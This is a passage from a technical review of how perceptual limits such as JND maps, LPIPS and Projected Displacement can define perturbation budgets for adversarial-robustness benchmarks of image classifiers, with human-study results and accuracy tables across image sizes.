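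*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives reasons for caution about such effects. In its experiments, people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and the agreement varied with the images, the label choices and the attack. It fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for these factors, and some of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues partly answer this objection by asking two different questions about the same pair of images. A general preference for the cleaner copy could not produce opposite answers to the two questions, but a faint tint or texture that people associate with cats still could.

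A change can influence people without their noticing it, whatever the cue. In the one-second comparisons described earlier, people judged pairs to be different hardly more often at 2 levels than when the pictures were identical. A budget set at the usual JND would allow larger changes, and the effect on people grows with ε. To rule out every influence on people, a budget would have to be stricter than a JND budget and smaller than any ε in common use.

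The naming results also seem to conflict with those from CIFAR-10, where some labels were lost at 8 levels. Veerabadran and colleagues used photographs at least 256 pixels wide, in which an object has far more detail to lose, and attacked different networks. Picture size may not be the whole explanation, because Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes did fool people on large photographs, especially when the attacked network was robust.

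### Robust models and human categories

A model that keeps the same label near each test picture may still sort pictures differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers strongly disagreed. For example, one might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each picture.

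Each classifier agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time, so the pictures were not simply too vague to name. Even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the classifiers agreed with them no more often than chance.

The design partly guaranteed an average of 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and people had to choose one of their labels, so each choice agreed with exactly one classifier. The lack of a clear winner is more informative, because Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier with human-like categories would have agreed with people about 86% of the time.

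A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

These pictures were not small changes to photographs, so the models did not fail at the task they were trained for. A test with a JND budget would not detect this problem either, because the budget only changes which pictures near a photograph the attacker may use.

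Models can also be too stable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes attacks that made large changes to CIFAR-10 pictures while keeping the model's original label. In a pilot with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on the originals to 63% at an L2 distance of 5 (about 23 levels root-mean-square) and 9% at a distance of 12. The model still gave the original label every time. A network with 45% robust accuracy was just as vulnerable to these attacks as an undefended one. The human sample is very small, but sampling error can't explain a fall from 85% to 9%.

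### Visible changes that a model should withstand

If people can't tell two pictures apart, they will give them the same name, except for small biases like the one at 2 levels. In Sharif and colleagues' terms, staying below the noticing threshold is therefore sufficient to preserve the label, but it isn't necessary. On large photographs, people begin to notice attacks at around 4 to 6 levels but still make few naming errors at 16, so a JND budget excludes all the attacks between those points.

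Models often fail in that range. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* tested its best CIFAR-10 network with pixel changes of up to 16 levels, using two attacks that work by trial and error, without the network's gradients. The researchers judged that these attacks mostly left the correct label unchanged. The network's accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 58.0% under AutoAttack at 8 levels. A test that stopped at the noticing threshold would miss these extra failures, though confirming how many pictures kept their labels would take a human naming study.

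Raising ε for every picture and every pattern is a poor way to include them. At 16 levels, some attacks make a frog look partly like a deer, and training a model to answer "frog" regardless teaches it the wrong thing. In the same paper, raising the training limit from 8 to 16 levels cut one standard method's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81% to 65%.

The main advantage of a JND budget is that nobody has to relabel the pictures. If the threshold is right, a changed answer is a clear error by the model. With a larger budget, people have to check which labels are still correct, as Bartoldson and colleagues did. Their three participants each named 5,258 pictures, including the originals, and the resulting list of invalid pictures applies only to attacks on one network. Testing a new model requires new attacks, which may invalidate the labels of different pictures.

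## Attack experiments with perceptual budgets

A perceptual limit is useful in a benchmark only if attacks can search nearly all the perturbations it permits. A weak search overstates robustness, however well the limit matches human vision. Limits based on JND maps are almost as easy to search as the L-infinity ball. Limits based on distances computed by neural networks are much harder to search, and attacks can exploit errors in those distances.

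### Searching within a JND map

A JND map gives each pixel value i a threshold Jᵢ. To turn the map into a budget, a tester chooses a multiple c and requires

|δᵢ| ≤ c · Jᵢ for every i

These limits form a box like the L-infinity ball, but with sides of different lengths. As with the caps from Weber's law, an attack can return to the budget by clipping each value to its own range. This gives the nearest permitted image because no pixel's limit depends on another's. The attack should also take steps proportional to Jᵢ, so that pixels with high thresholds reach their limits as quickly as the rest. With the substitution δᵢ = c · Jᵢ · uᵢ, each uᵢ runs from −1 to 1, so a standard L-infinity attack on u handles both the clipping and the step sizes.

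The toy classifier introduced earlier adds the first and third pixel values, subtracts twice the second and outputs "A" if the result is positive. If its pixels of 10, 120 and 250 each lie in a plain area, the map's luminance formula gives them thresholds of 15.2, 3.5 and 5.9 levels. At c = 1, the lowest score an attacker can reach is 0 − 246 + 245 = −1, so the output changes. At c = 0.5, the lowest score is 3 − 242 + 248 = 9, so the output stays "A".

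The result at c = 0.5 is a certificate, a proof that no permitted change alters the answer. One method of certifying a real network also starts with the lowest and highest value of each pixel. It then calculates the range of every number the network computes from them and checks that the correct label always scores highest. This method handles unequal ranges as easily as equal ones. However, an existing certificate for ε = 8 covers a JND box only if none of the box's caps exceeds 8 levels.

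The JND map has to be computed from the original image and stay fixed during the attack. In the iterative version of AdvJND, Zhang and colleagues recompute the map from the altered image at every step. Noise added in one step can then count as texture in the next, which raises the limit on further noise.

### Limits that combine changes

Separate caps on each pixel ignore how small changes add up. A tester could instead limit the pooled change D, but then how far each pixel can change depends on how much the others have changed. Let hᵢ be the rise in the classifier's error when pixel i changes by one threshold. In a JND box, the most damaging small step changes every pixel by its full allowance, even those that barely affect the error. Under a pooled limit with exponent β, the most damaging small step changes pixel i by a number of thresholds proportional to |hᵢ|^(1/(β−1)). If β is 4, a pixel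 with eight times the effect on the error changes by only twice as many thresholds.

Bringing an attack's changes back within the budget also takes more work, but it remains practical if the limit pools pixel changes directly. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limit the total of all changes, which is pooling with β = 1 and equal thresholds. They also cap the change to each pixel value. Their method subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, stopping at zero, and reduces any change still above the cap to the cap. It searches for the amount that brings the total within the limit. Suppose an attack proposes changes of 10, 4 and 1 levels, the cap is 6 and the total may not exceed 8. Subtracting 2 leaves 8, 2 and 0, and the cap reduces the 8 to 6, for a total of 8. The same procedure would work with a different cap for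 each pixel, so it could use a JND map.

A quicker method is to run the attack without the cap and clip the result at the end. In the example, this gives changes of 7, 1 and 0, then 6, 1 and 0. Part of the total is left unused, and the attack cannot make up the loss elsewhere. Shirian and colleagues found that applying the cap during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping afterwards.

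Full models of human vision such as ColorVideoVDP are even harder to use as attack limits, because they adjust for masking before pooling. No simple formula gives the nearest image within such a limit, so a tester would have to use approximate searches like those used for learned distances.

### Attacks built on human thresholds

Three attacks from 2020 used JND models to make altered images look better. A benchmark would need a model's accuracy under the strongest attack found within a stated multiple of the JND map, and none of the papers reports this.

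Zhang and colleagues square the threshold map and rescale it so that the pixel with the highest threshold gets the full ε. They then divide any limit below ε/2 by 4. In their main test, ε was 0.2 of the full scale, or 51 levels, so a pixel with half the highest threshold was allowed only about 3 levels. The rescaling also removes the link to human thresholds. If the highest threshold in an image is 20 levels, the limit at that pixel is 2.6 JNDs, but if it is 6 levels, the limit is 8.5 JNDs.

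The restriction barely weakened the iterative attack on photographs. On a small selection of ImageNet images, the classifier's accuracy was 97.8% without an attack, 1.3% under the unrestricted attack and 2.4% under the restricted one. On simple pictures of clothing, which have little texture to hide changes, accuracy was 5.7% without the restriction and 16.6% with it. The researchers judged that their images at 51 levels looked about as good as ordinary attacks at 2.6 levels, but they based this on sample images and edge measurements and did not ask outside observers.

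Wang and colleagues did collect people's judgments. They state the budget as |δᵢ| ≤ Jᵢ, where Jᵢ is the pixel's visibility threshold, but their attacks allow 2.2 to 2.35 times that threshold. At 2.2 times, a pixel with a threshold of 3 levels may change by 6.6, and one with a threshold of 14.1, like the grass described earlier, may change by 31. They also tried a version whose limits depend on how coarse or fine the changes are. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and sets the changes to each pattern according to a visibility threshold.

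They made attacks on one network and tested them on six others, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They adjusted the attacks' strengths so that each method fooled the networks about equally often. Ten volunteers then saw each altered image beside its original for two seconds and rated its quality from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). Each cell in the table gives the average attack success and the average rating.

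| Underlying attack | Uniform cap of 14 levels | Scaled JND map | Thresholds by fineness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 27.8%, rated 1.79 | 27.8%, rated 2.88 | 29.8%, rated 3.79 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 38.6%, rated 2.12 | 38.8%, rated 3.17 | 39.5%, rated 3.80 |
| Repeated steps with random resizing | 49.5%, rated 2.15 | 50.3%, rated 3.15 | 50.5%, rated 3.58 |

At equal attack success, the JND map raised the rating by about one point, and thresholds that vary with fineness raised it by 1.4 to 2 points. These results support using perceptual models to decide where and how to change an image. They do not show that the changes went unnoticed, because no average rating reached 4, the score for slight distortion, and nobody rated images made at exactly one threshold.

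GreedyFool, the attack by Liu and colleagues, adds up a visibility score over the changed pixels but has no budget. The score rises with the size of the change and the weight given to the colour channel being changed, and falls with the amount of texture in the surrounding 3 × 3 pixels. The attack generates 12,000 candidate pixel changes, ranks them by how much they lower the classifier's confidence per unit of visibility, and applies the highest-ranked ones until the label changes.

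Because the attack had no limit, it succeeded on every image. A tester could still calculate robust accuracy by counting the images for which the lowest score found exceeds a chosen limit. This score is risky for that purpose because a large change to one pixel adds little to it. In ten CIFAR-10 examples, GreedyFool altered only one or two pixels per image, but it changed a colour value by more than 70 levels in six of them, and by 247 in one.

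Sixty people rated how different GreedyFool's thumbnails looked from the originals. They rated its images the least altered in all ten classes, but the comparison included only two other attacks, both of which also change individual pixels. It therefore provides no evidence about whether GreedyFool's perceptual score is better than an L-infinity limit.

### Thresholds that belong to a model

Some researchers use "JND" for a machine's threshold. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*, Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021) gradually alter an image until a model first mislabels it, and call the resulting change the model's JND. They assess their images with automatic quality measures, not human observers. In *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the largest distortion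 of a network's internal activations that leaves its performance nearly unchanged.

Neither threshold can serve as a perturbation budget. If each model were tested only up to the change that first fools it, every model would pass, and a fragile model would get an easier test than a robust one.

### Limits set by a learned distance

LPIPS, the best-known learned distance, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each of two images. Each layer of the network produces a grid of positions, with a list of activations at each one. LPIPS scales every list to length 1. In the version used by Laidlaw and colleagues, the distance is then

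d(x₁, x₂) = √( Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖a(x₁) − a(x₂)‖² )

where a(x) is the scaled list for image x. If the activations at one position are 3 and 4, the scaled list is 0.6 and 0.8. A change that doubles them to 6 and 8 leaves the scaled list the same, so that position adds nothing to the distance. The original version of LPIPS also weights the activations according to human judgements of similarity.

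The perturbation budget contains every image whose distance d is at or below a chosen limit. Laidlaw and colleagues usually compute d with AlexNet, an older classifier, because its distances matched their human data best. They built two attacks for this budget.

Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) adapts the usual step-by-step attack. For a small change δ, it approximates the change in the scaled activations as Aδ, where the matrix A records how strongly each pixel value affects each activation. It looks for the δ that raises the classifier's error most while keeping ‖Aδ‖ within the step size. The solution is proportional to (AᵀA)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the error. Computing this exactly would take too long, so the attack approximates it in five iterations. If the resulting image exceeds the budget, the attack searches for a nearby one within it.

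The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty during the search. It maximises

error − λ · max(0, d − limit)

so a change costs nothing until it exceeds the limit. The attack starts with λ at 0.01 and raises it tenfold, up to 100, whenever the result lies outside the budget. If the final image is still outside, the attack moves it back in.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained classifiers on images attacked within an LPIPS limit, a method they call perceptual adversarial training. They tested these and other classifiers on the 100-class subset of ImageNet with five attacks: L-infinity at 4 levels, L2, changes to JPEG data, small spatial shifts and recolouring. The table shows accuracy in percent, and "All five" is the share of images still classified correctly under all five attacks. PPGD and LPA used an LPIPS limit of 0.5.

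| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | All five | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 12.3 | 22.0 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual, with the classifier's own activations | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 2.4 |
| Perceptual, with AlexNet's activations | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 31.1 | 1.6 |

Training against L-infinity attacks gave the best protection against them and some against recolouring (37.5% accuracy), but little against the other three. The L2 attack cut that classifier's accuracy to 3.7%, with a root-mean-square change of only about 3.1 levels on a 224 × 224 image. The L-infinity attack could change every value by 4 levels, but left accuracy at 55.7%. People noticed the two attacks about equally often, in 12% and 11% of pairs. A classifier can therefore score well inside the usual L-infinity ball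 and still be very vulnerable to other changes that are about as visible.

Perceptual training protected against a much wider range of changes without using any of the five attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best version classified 27.8% of images correctly under four attacks, compared with 21.4% for a classifier trained directly on all four and 1.0% for one trained only on L-infinity attacks. But perceptual training gave lower accuracy on unaltered images and, on both data sets, less protection against L-infinity attacks.

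The 32.5% figure doesn't measure robust accuracy against all unnoticed changes, because five attacks can't cover them all and people noticed one of the five, the recolouring, in 42% of pairs. LPA, which searches directly within the LPIPS budget, cut the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

### What the correlation with human judgements shows

Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between AlexNet's LPIPS distances and the rate at which people noticed changes in the one-second comparisons described earlier. They calculated it from 21 data points, each the average for one of seven attacks at one of three sizes. The correlation shows that LPIPS orders these groups well, partly because larger attacks usually have larger distances and higher noticing rates. It doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular image.

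Even the group averages differ widely at the same limit. The table compares the two LPIPS attacks on classifiers that had undergone perceptual training.

| LPIPS limit | PPGD: noticed | PPGD: classifier error | LPA: noticed | LPA: classifier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 47.9% | 14% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% | 27% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 91.8% | 45% | 100.0% |

After the simple correction for false alarms, people noticed about 5% of PPGD's changes at an LPIPS limit of 0.5, but 24% of LPA's. The limit therefore doesn't determine how visible the changes are. Part of the gap may arise because PPGD stopped further inside the limit, but a perceptual budget has to limit visibility even for the strongest attack.

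The LPIPS attacks are still useful for finding failures. At a limit of 0.5, LPA raised the error of the classifier trained with AlexNet's activations by 74 percentage points, from 24.3% to 98.4%. By the worst-case calculation used earlier, unnoticed changes account for at least 50 of those points, compared with at least 19 for the L-infinity attack at 4 levels on a different classifier. A search guided by LPIPS can therefore find more failures caused by unnoticed changes than a search within the usual L-infinity ball, provided that people check how visible the changes are.

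### How an attack exploits a metric's errors

A perceptual distance can be accurate on average and still fail as a limit on attacks. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the true visibility. Over many pairs of images, the errors cancel. But among 1,000 random changes, the largest underestimate will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations, or 65%, so the measured visibility of a change that people can plainly see may be only about a third of its true value.

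An attacker can find such errors without deliberately looking for them. Larger changes fool a classifier more easily, so a search for the most damaging change within the limit favours changes whose visibility the distance underestimates. Gradients make this search far more efficient than random trials because they show which pixel changes add the most classifier error per unit of measured distance. The LPA results fit this pattern, since LPA was both more damaging and more visible than PPGD at every limit.

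LPIPS can also permit an obvious change in one spot, because it averages differences over the whole image. AlexNet's activations in the five layers compared are never negative, so no position's term in a layer's average can exceed 2, and the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. If an attack changed the activations as much as possible at 2.5% of the positions in each layer and left the rest alone, the distance would be √(10 × 0.025) = 0.5. In a 224 × 224 image, 2.5% of the area is a square about 35 pixels wide. A real attacker would get a smaller patch, because positions in deeper layers respond to wide, overlapping areas, but the change could still be obvious.

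In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues regard vulnerability to attack as a general problem for neural perceptual distances. The problem is most direct when the distance uses activations from the classifier under attack, because the attacker can then manipulate one network both to cause a misclassification and to keep the measured distance within the limit.

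JND maps have errors too, such as the doubtful thresholds in dark areas, and an attack will exploit them. But no pixel can change by more than c · Jᵢ, and a tester can see in advance where the largest caps lie. LPIPS sets no such bound for individual pixels. Adding an L-infinity cap to an LPIPS limit would provide one, but would also exclude some large changes that people don't notice.

### A limit based on other classes

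Muthukumar and colleagues propose a limit meant to preserve the correct label instead of hiding the change. Their measure, Projected Displacement, calculates how far a perturbation moves an image towards training images of other classes. For each of those images, let u be the direction from the original to it, with length 1, and let r be the distance between the two. The threat of a perturbation is

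threat(δ) = the largest value of max(δ · u, 0) / (r/2)

A threat of 1 means the perturbation moves the input halfway towards an image of another class. If that image is 100 units away and the perturbation moves the input 30 units in that direction, the threat is 30/50 = 0.6. Noise at right angles to the directions of all images from other classes has a threat of zero, however visible it is.

This makes the limit much looser than a JND budget for changes such as noise and blur. Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, at five strengths each, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. A single Projected Displacement threshold could allow most of the corruptions while excluding changes that turned one photograph into another from a different class. An L-infinity limit couldn't separate the two groups. DreamSim, a learned distance adjusted to human judgements of similarity, separated them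 about as well as Projected Displacement. The researchers treated the corruptions as leaving the label unchanged and did not report testing whether outside observers could still name the objects.

Projected Displacement is easier to search than a learned distance. Each direction u adds one flat boundary, so the permitted perturbations form a convex set, meaning that any point between two permitted perturbations is also permitted. An attack can return to the set quickly by shrinking the whole perturbation, or find the nearest permitted point with a slower iterative calculation. The approximation depends on which training images represent the other classes. By default, the method uses 50 per class and assumes that the label changes halfway between the original image and each of them.

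When Muthukumar and colleagues combined the new limit with an L-infinity ball of 16 levels, the accuracy of the best of six RobustBench models rose from 25% to 32%. Another model's accuracy rose from 4% to 17%, moving it from last place to fifth. These figures may overstate robustness, because the researchers ran AutoAttack inside the ball and only then adjusted the resulting images to fit the new limit. The results from Shirian and colleagues show how much this can weaken an attack. Muthukumar and colleagues also note that attacks adapted to a limit often produce lower accuracy.

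### Perceptual measures alongside a norm

A tester can also keep a norm as the limit and report perceptual distances as well. Shirian and colleagues do this with LPIPS and DISTS, another learned distance. They allow a total change of about 5,100 levels per ImageNet picture, then add a cap on each value. For one attack on a standard ImageNet classifier, a cap of 4 levels reduced attack success only from 89.0% to 85.0%. In selected ImageNet tests, capped attacks also had lower LPIPS and DISTS distances. This suggests that attacks can often spread out their changes with little loss of success, but the lower distances do not prove that people would notice the changes less.

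The study of vision-language models described at the start uses LPIPS in a similar way. The average LPIPS distance was slightly lower for the attack at ε = 8 (0.067) than for cropping two pixels and resizing (0.074). A limit of 0.07 would therefore admit the average attack but reject the average crop, even though a person who hadn't seen the original would have little chance of noticing the missing pixels. Comparing attacks with familiar edits makes LPIPS figures easier to interpret, and also shows that LPIPS responds strongly to slight shifts that may not matter to an inspector.

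### Cost and comparability

L-infinity results are easy to compare because ε and the image format define the ball completely. An LPIPS limit also depends on the choice of network, layers and weights. Laidlaw and colleagues report that distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50, so they paired a limit of 0.5 for AlexNet with 0.25 for distances computed from the classifier itself.

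Results also depend heavily on how the attack brings an image back within the budget. For the same perceptually trained classifier and an LPIPS limit of 0.5, accuracy under PPGD was 45.2% with a routine that moved back along the straight line to the original image and 28.7% with one that followed the gradient of the distance. Under LPA, accuracy was 4.2% and 2.4% with the same two routines. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about which routine was used throughout, but the published LPA figure matches the gradient-based one. L-infinity balls and JND boxes avoid this problem because clipping is exact.

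An attack that clips exactly to its budget can still miss successful perturbations within that budget. In one test on an ImageNet classifier, Shirian and colleagues tightened the cap to 4 levels, and measured attack success rose from 63.5% to 67.25%. Every perturbation allowed under the tighter cap is also allowed under the looser one, so the search under the looser cap must have missed some successful attacks.

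LPIPS attacks take several times as much computing as a simple norm attack. With 40 steps and a separate AlexNet, PPGD needs about 1,600 forward and backward passes through the networks per image, and LPA about 1,000, by the formulas Laidlaw and colleagues give. A plain L-infinity attack with 200 steps needs 400. The extra computing is manageable for a benchmark, and perceptual training took only slightly longer than ordinary adversarial training. GreedyFool is much slower, averaging 38 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 95 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on a desktop computer with one graphics card, according to Liu and colleagues.

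A JND box adds almost no computation, since a tester calculates each map once. It is harder to agree on which map to use. Published formulas differ, as described earlier, and Zhang and colleagues compute a separate map for each colour, whereas Wang and colleagues use one for all three. The attacks also use different multiples of the map. If testers published the thresholds for every test image and the value of c, other researchers could run attacks with exactly the same budget, even if they disagreed with the model used to calculate the thresholds.

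## Measurements on high-resolution and multi-scale images

A threshold map sets how many levels each pixel may change, but not how large a pixel looks to the viewer or how many pixels the model reads. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, most ImageNet tests use images 224 pixels wide, and some recent tests use street photographs 2,048 pixels wide. A single ε or a JND map that hides changes at one of these sizes may not hide them at another.

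### One pattern on three screens

On a monitor with pixels 0.25 mm wide, viewed from 60 cm away, one degree of the visual field covers about 10.5 mm, or 42 pixels. Stripes one pixel wide take two pixels per cycle, so they have 21 cycles per degree, where human contrast sensitivity is low. If the software enlarges a CIFAR image eight times by repeating each pixel, the same stripes have only 2.6 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is close to its peak.

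The table estimates how strong such stripes must be for a viewer to see them on mid-grey, using the same two formulas as the earlier estimate for one-pixel stripes. The tablet is a 2024 iPad Pro held at 35 cm. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2024) gives its resolution at that distance as 65 pixels per degree.

| How the image is shown | Cycles per degree | Smallest visible difference in light | Smallest visible ε |
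|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged eight times, monitor at 60 cm | 2.6 | 1% | 1 level |
| Actual size, monitor at 60 cm | 21 | 10% | 3 levels |
| Actual size, tablet at 35 cm | 32.5 | 61% | 19 levels |

At ε = 2, a viewer should see the stripes only in the enlarged thumbnail. At ε = 8, they should be visible on the monitor at either size, but not on the tablet.

The thresholds for the finest stripes are probably too high. By these formulas, even black and white stripes would vanish at about 40 cycles per degree. Ashraf and colleagues measured the real limit by sliding a screen towards and away from 18 observers. On average, the observers could make out high-contrast stripes up to 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, and some reached 120 pixels per degree. A limit based on the average viewer would therefore allow patterns that people with sharper eyes can see.

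The limit was almost as high for red-green patterns, at 89 pixels per degree, but only 53 for yellow-violet ones. It also fell by a factor of 2.3 for black-and-white patterns seen 10 degrees away from the point of gaze. A viewer can look anywhere in a picture, so a perturbation limit meant to ensure stealth has to be set as if the viewer looks straight at every pixel.

### How each limit changes with image size

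An L-infinity limit puts the same cap on the change to each pixel at every image size. Whether extra pixels help the attacker depends on the model. If each of the toy classifier's three pixels becomes a 4 × 4 block and the classifier averages each block, an attack at ε = 8 can still lower the score by only 32. The extra pixels help the attacker only if the classifier responds to patterns inside the blocks.

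Other norms change with the number of pixels, even when the picture is shown at the same physical size and the perturbation looks identical. Repeating pixels to enlarge a picture and its perturbation k times in each direction multiplies the perturbation's p-norm by k^(2/p). Doubling the width and height therefore doubles the L2 norm, multiplies the 4-norm by 1.4 and leaves the L-infinity norm unchanged.

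Pooled JND limits have the same problem. When β is 4, changing every pixel by its full threshold gives a pooled change D of about 15 for a 224 × 224 image, as calculated earlier, and about 38 for a 2048 × 1024 image. If the larger image also fills more of the viewer's visual field, some of that increase reflects a more visible change. The rest comes from dividing the same area into more pixels, and a tester can remove it by weighting each pixel by the area it covers in the visual field.

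Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, had to choose such a correction for the L2 norm. At 224 pixels they used a limit of 2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 1.3 levels. Keeping that limit at 448 pixels would halve the root-mean-square change, so they raised the limit to 4, in proportion to the width. But this also lets an attacker change 16 values by the full scale, compared with 4 values under the old limit. Singh and colleagues therefore regard comparisons of L2 robustness across image sizes as a matter of judgement.

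### Limits before and after resizing

Most classifiers resize a picture before processing it. Suppose the software averages each 4 × 4 block into one pixel, and an attacker randomly raises or lowers each original pixel by 8 levels. These independent changes have a standard deviation of 8, but the average of 16 of them has a standard deviation of 8/√16 = 2, so the noise that reaches the model is a quarter as large. One-pixel stripes that alternate between +8 and −8 average to zero, while a shift of 8 levels across a whole block reaches the model unchanged.

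An attacker who knows about the resizing will therefore shift whole blocks. Alternating blocks form a pattern of 5.2 cycles per degree on the monitor described above, which is much easier to see than the one-pixel stripes. So resizing removes many of the least visible attacks and leaves coarse ones.

With this kind of averaging, applying an L-infinity limit before or after resizing makes almost no difference to the model. A limit of 8 on the original pixels allows the same changes to the averaged pixels as a limit of 8 applied after resizing, except for differences due to rounding and at the ends of the pixel scale.

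The thresholds in a JND map depend heavily on whether the tester computes the map before or after resizing the image. The mid-grey grass described earlier had a local contrast of 104 levels and a threshold of 14.1. If its texture varied independently from pixel to pixel, the averaging done in resizing would cut the contrast to about 26 levels and the threshold to 5.1. A tester who computed the map before resizing would then let the attacker shift the averaged pixels by 14.1 levels instead of 5.1. Real grass has some coarser texture that survives averaging, so the difference would be smaller.

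*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that some resizing software samples only a few original pixels for each new one instead of averaging. If the software reads one pixel in 16, an attacker who changes only those pixels by 8 levels still shifts every pixel the model receives by 8. Compared with changing every original pixel, this reduces the root-mean-square change to the original from 8 levels to 2 and halves the pooled change D when β is 4.

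Without a cap on how much each pixel can change, an attacker can hide a second picture in the pixels that the resizer samples. The full-size image looks unchanged to a person, but the model receives the hidden picture. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* found that such attacks almost always succeeded against an Inception classifier with a vulnerable resizer, but almost never when the resizer averaged over many pixels. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the weakness to resizers weighting pixels unequally, and lists area scaling, a form of averaging, among the defences.

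A limit meant to ensure stealth should apply before resizing, because the viewer sees the original file. The attack must then calculate its steps through both the resizing software and the classifier. Applying the limit after resizing is simpler and works as a fixed test of the classifier alone, but it doesn't measure how visible a successful attack on the original file would be.

### Tiles and overviews

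Newer models that interpret both pictures and text often avoid shrinking large images. *Xuanwu* (2026) describes one that divides a picture into up to 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and also reads a shrunken overview. A picture of 2048 × 1024 pixels would need only slight shrinking, to 1792 × 896, to fit a grid of four tiles by two. A 448 × 448 overview would average about ten original pixels into one. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels would keep most of its strength in the tiles but fall to about 2.5 levels in the overview.

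An attacker could mislead the model through both views by splitting the allowance of ε = 8, for example into a fine pattern of 4 levels for the tiles and a coarse shift of 4 levels for the overview. An attack on one tile at a time would miss this combination, so the test has to run the whole model on a single altered picture.

A cap on each pixel works the same way whether the attack handles the picture whole or in tiles, but a pooled limit does not. If each of eight tiles has a D of 1, the whole picture has a D of 8^(1/4), or about 1.7. LPIPS averages over the picture, so a limit on the whole picture can let a single tile exceed it. With eight equal tiles and the version of LPIPS used by Laidlaw and colleagues, an attacker who changed only one tile could reach a distance in that tile of about √8, or 2.8, times the limit.

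### Where JND maps fail

A JND map measures brightness and texture in windows of a fixed number of pixels. Wu and colleagues, for example, judge how irregular a texture is from the surrounding 21 × 21 pixels. On the monitor at 60 cm, that window covers half a degree of the visual field. In the enlarged CIFAR image, it covers four degrees, about two-thirds of the picture's width. Masking in human vision depends on distances in the visual field, so the same window cannot be right for both.

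The thresholds are also specific to one viewing distance. In the brightness test described earlier, people sat four image heights away. At that distance, an image 512 pixels high has about 36 pixels per degree, one 1,024 pixels high has 72, and a CIFAR thumbnail has only 2. Reproducing the test therefore requires knowing the image size in pixels as well as the distance in image heights.

Viewers can also zoom in. Magnifying the image fourfold on the monitor reduces the stripes from 21 to 5.2 cycles per degree and lowers the estimated threshold from 10% to just over 1%. Even stripes of 1 level, which differ in light by about 3%, should then be visible. If the inspector can zoom, a stealth limit has to hold at every magnification, so it would need to be nearly as strict for fine patterns as for coarse ones.

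When the viewer cannot zoom, a model can still use detail that a person at a normal distance cannot see. On the tablet, a limit based on human thresholds could allow one-pixel stripes of up to 18 levels. If these stripes change the model's answer, the failure is real, because an attacker could exploit it without the viewer noticing. A test using an L-infinity ball of 8 levels would miss that attack, as would one using a JND map on untextured mid-grey, where the map's threshold is 3 levels at any viewing distance.

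Models such as ColorVideoVDP avoid most of these problems by taking the screen and viewing distance as inputs. A benchmark that used such a model would still have to specify a viewing condition, or test several and require the change to go unnoticed in all of them.

### Robust accuracy at different image sizes

Singh and colleagues measured how image size affects classifiers trained to resist attacks of 4 levels on 224-pixel images. They resized the ImageNet test pictures and applied the L-infinity limit to the resized versions, without retraining the classifiers. The table gives the percent accuracy of their ConvNeXt-B network, measured with AutoAttack.

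| ε (levels) | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

Larger images give the classifier more detail, which raises its accuracy, but they also give the attacker more values to change. At ε = 4, the benefit of more detail is greater up to 256 or 288 pixels, and all eight networks for which Singh and colleagues report a best size did best at one of those sizes. At ε = 8, the attacker's advantage outweighs that benefit at a smaller size, and accuracy is already lower at 288 pixels than at 224. When the researchers scaled the L2 limit with the image width, larger images improved L2 robustness only slightly.

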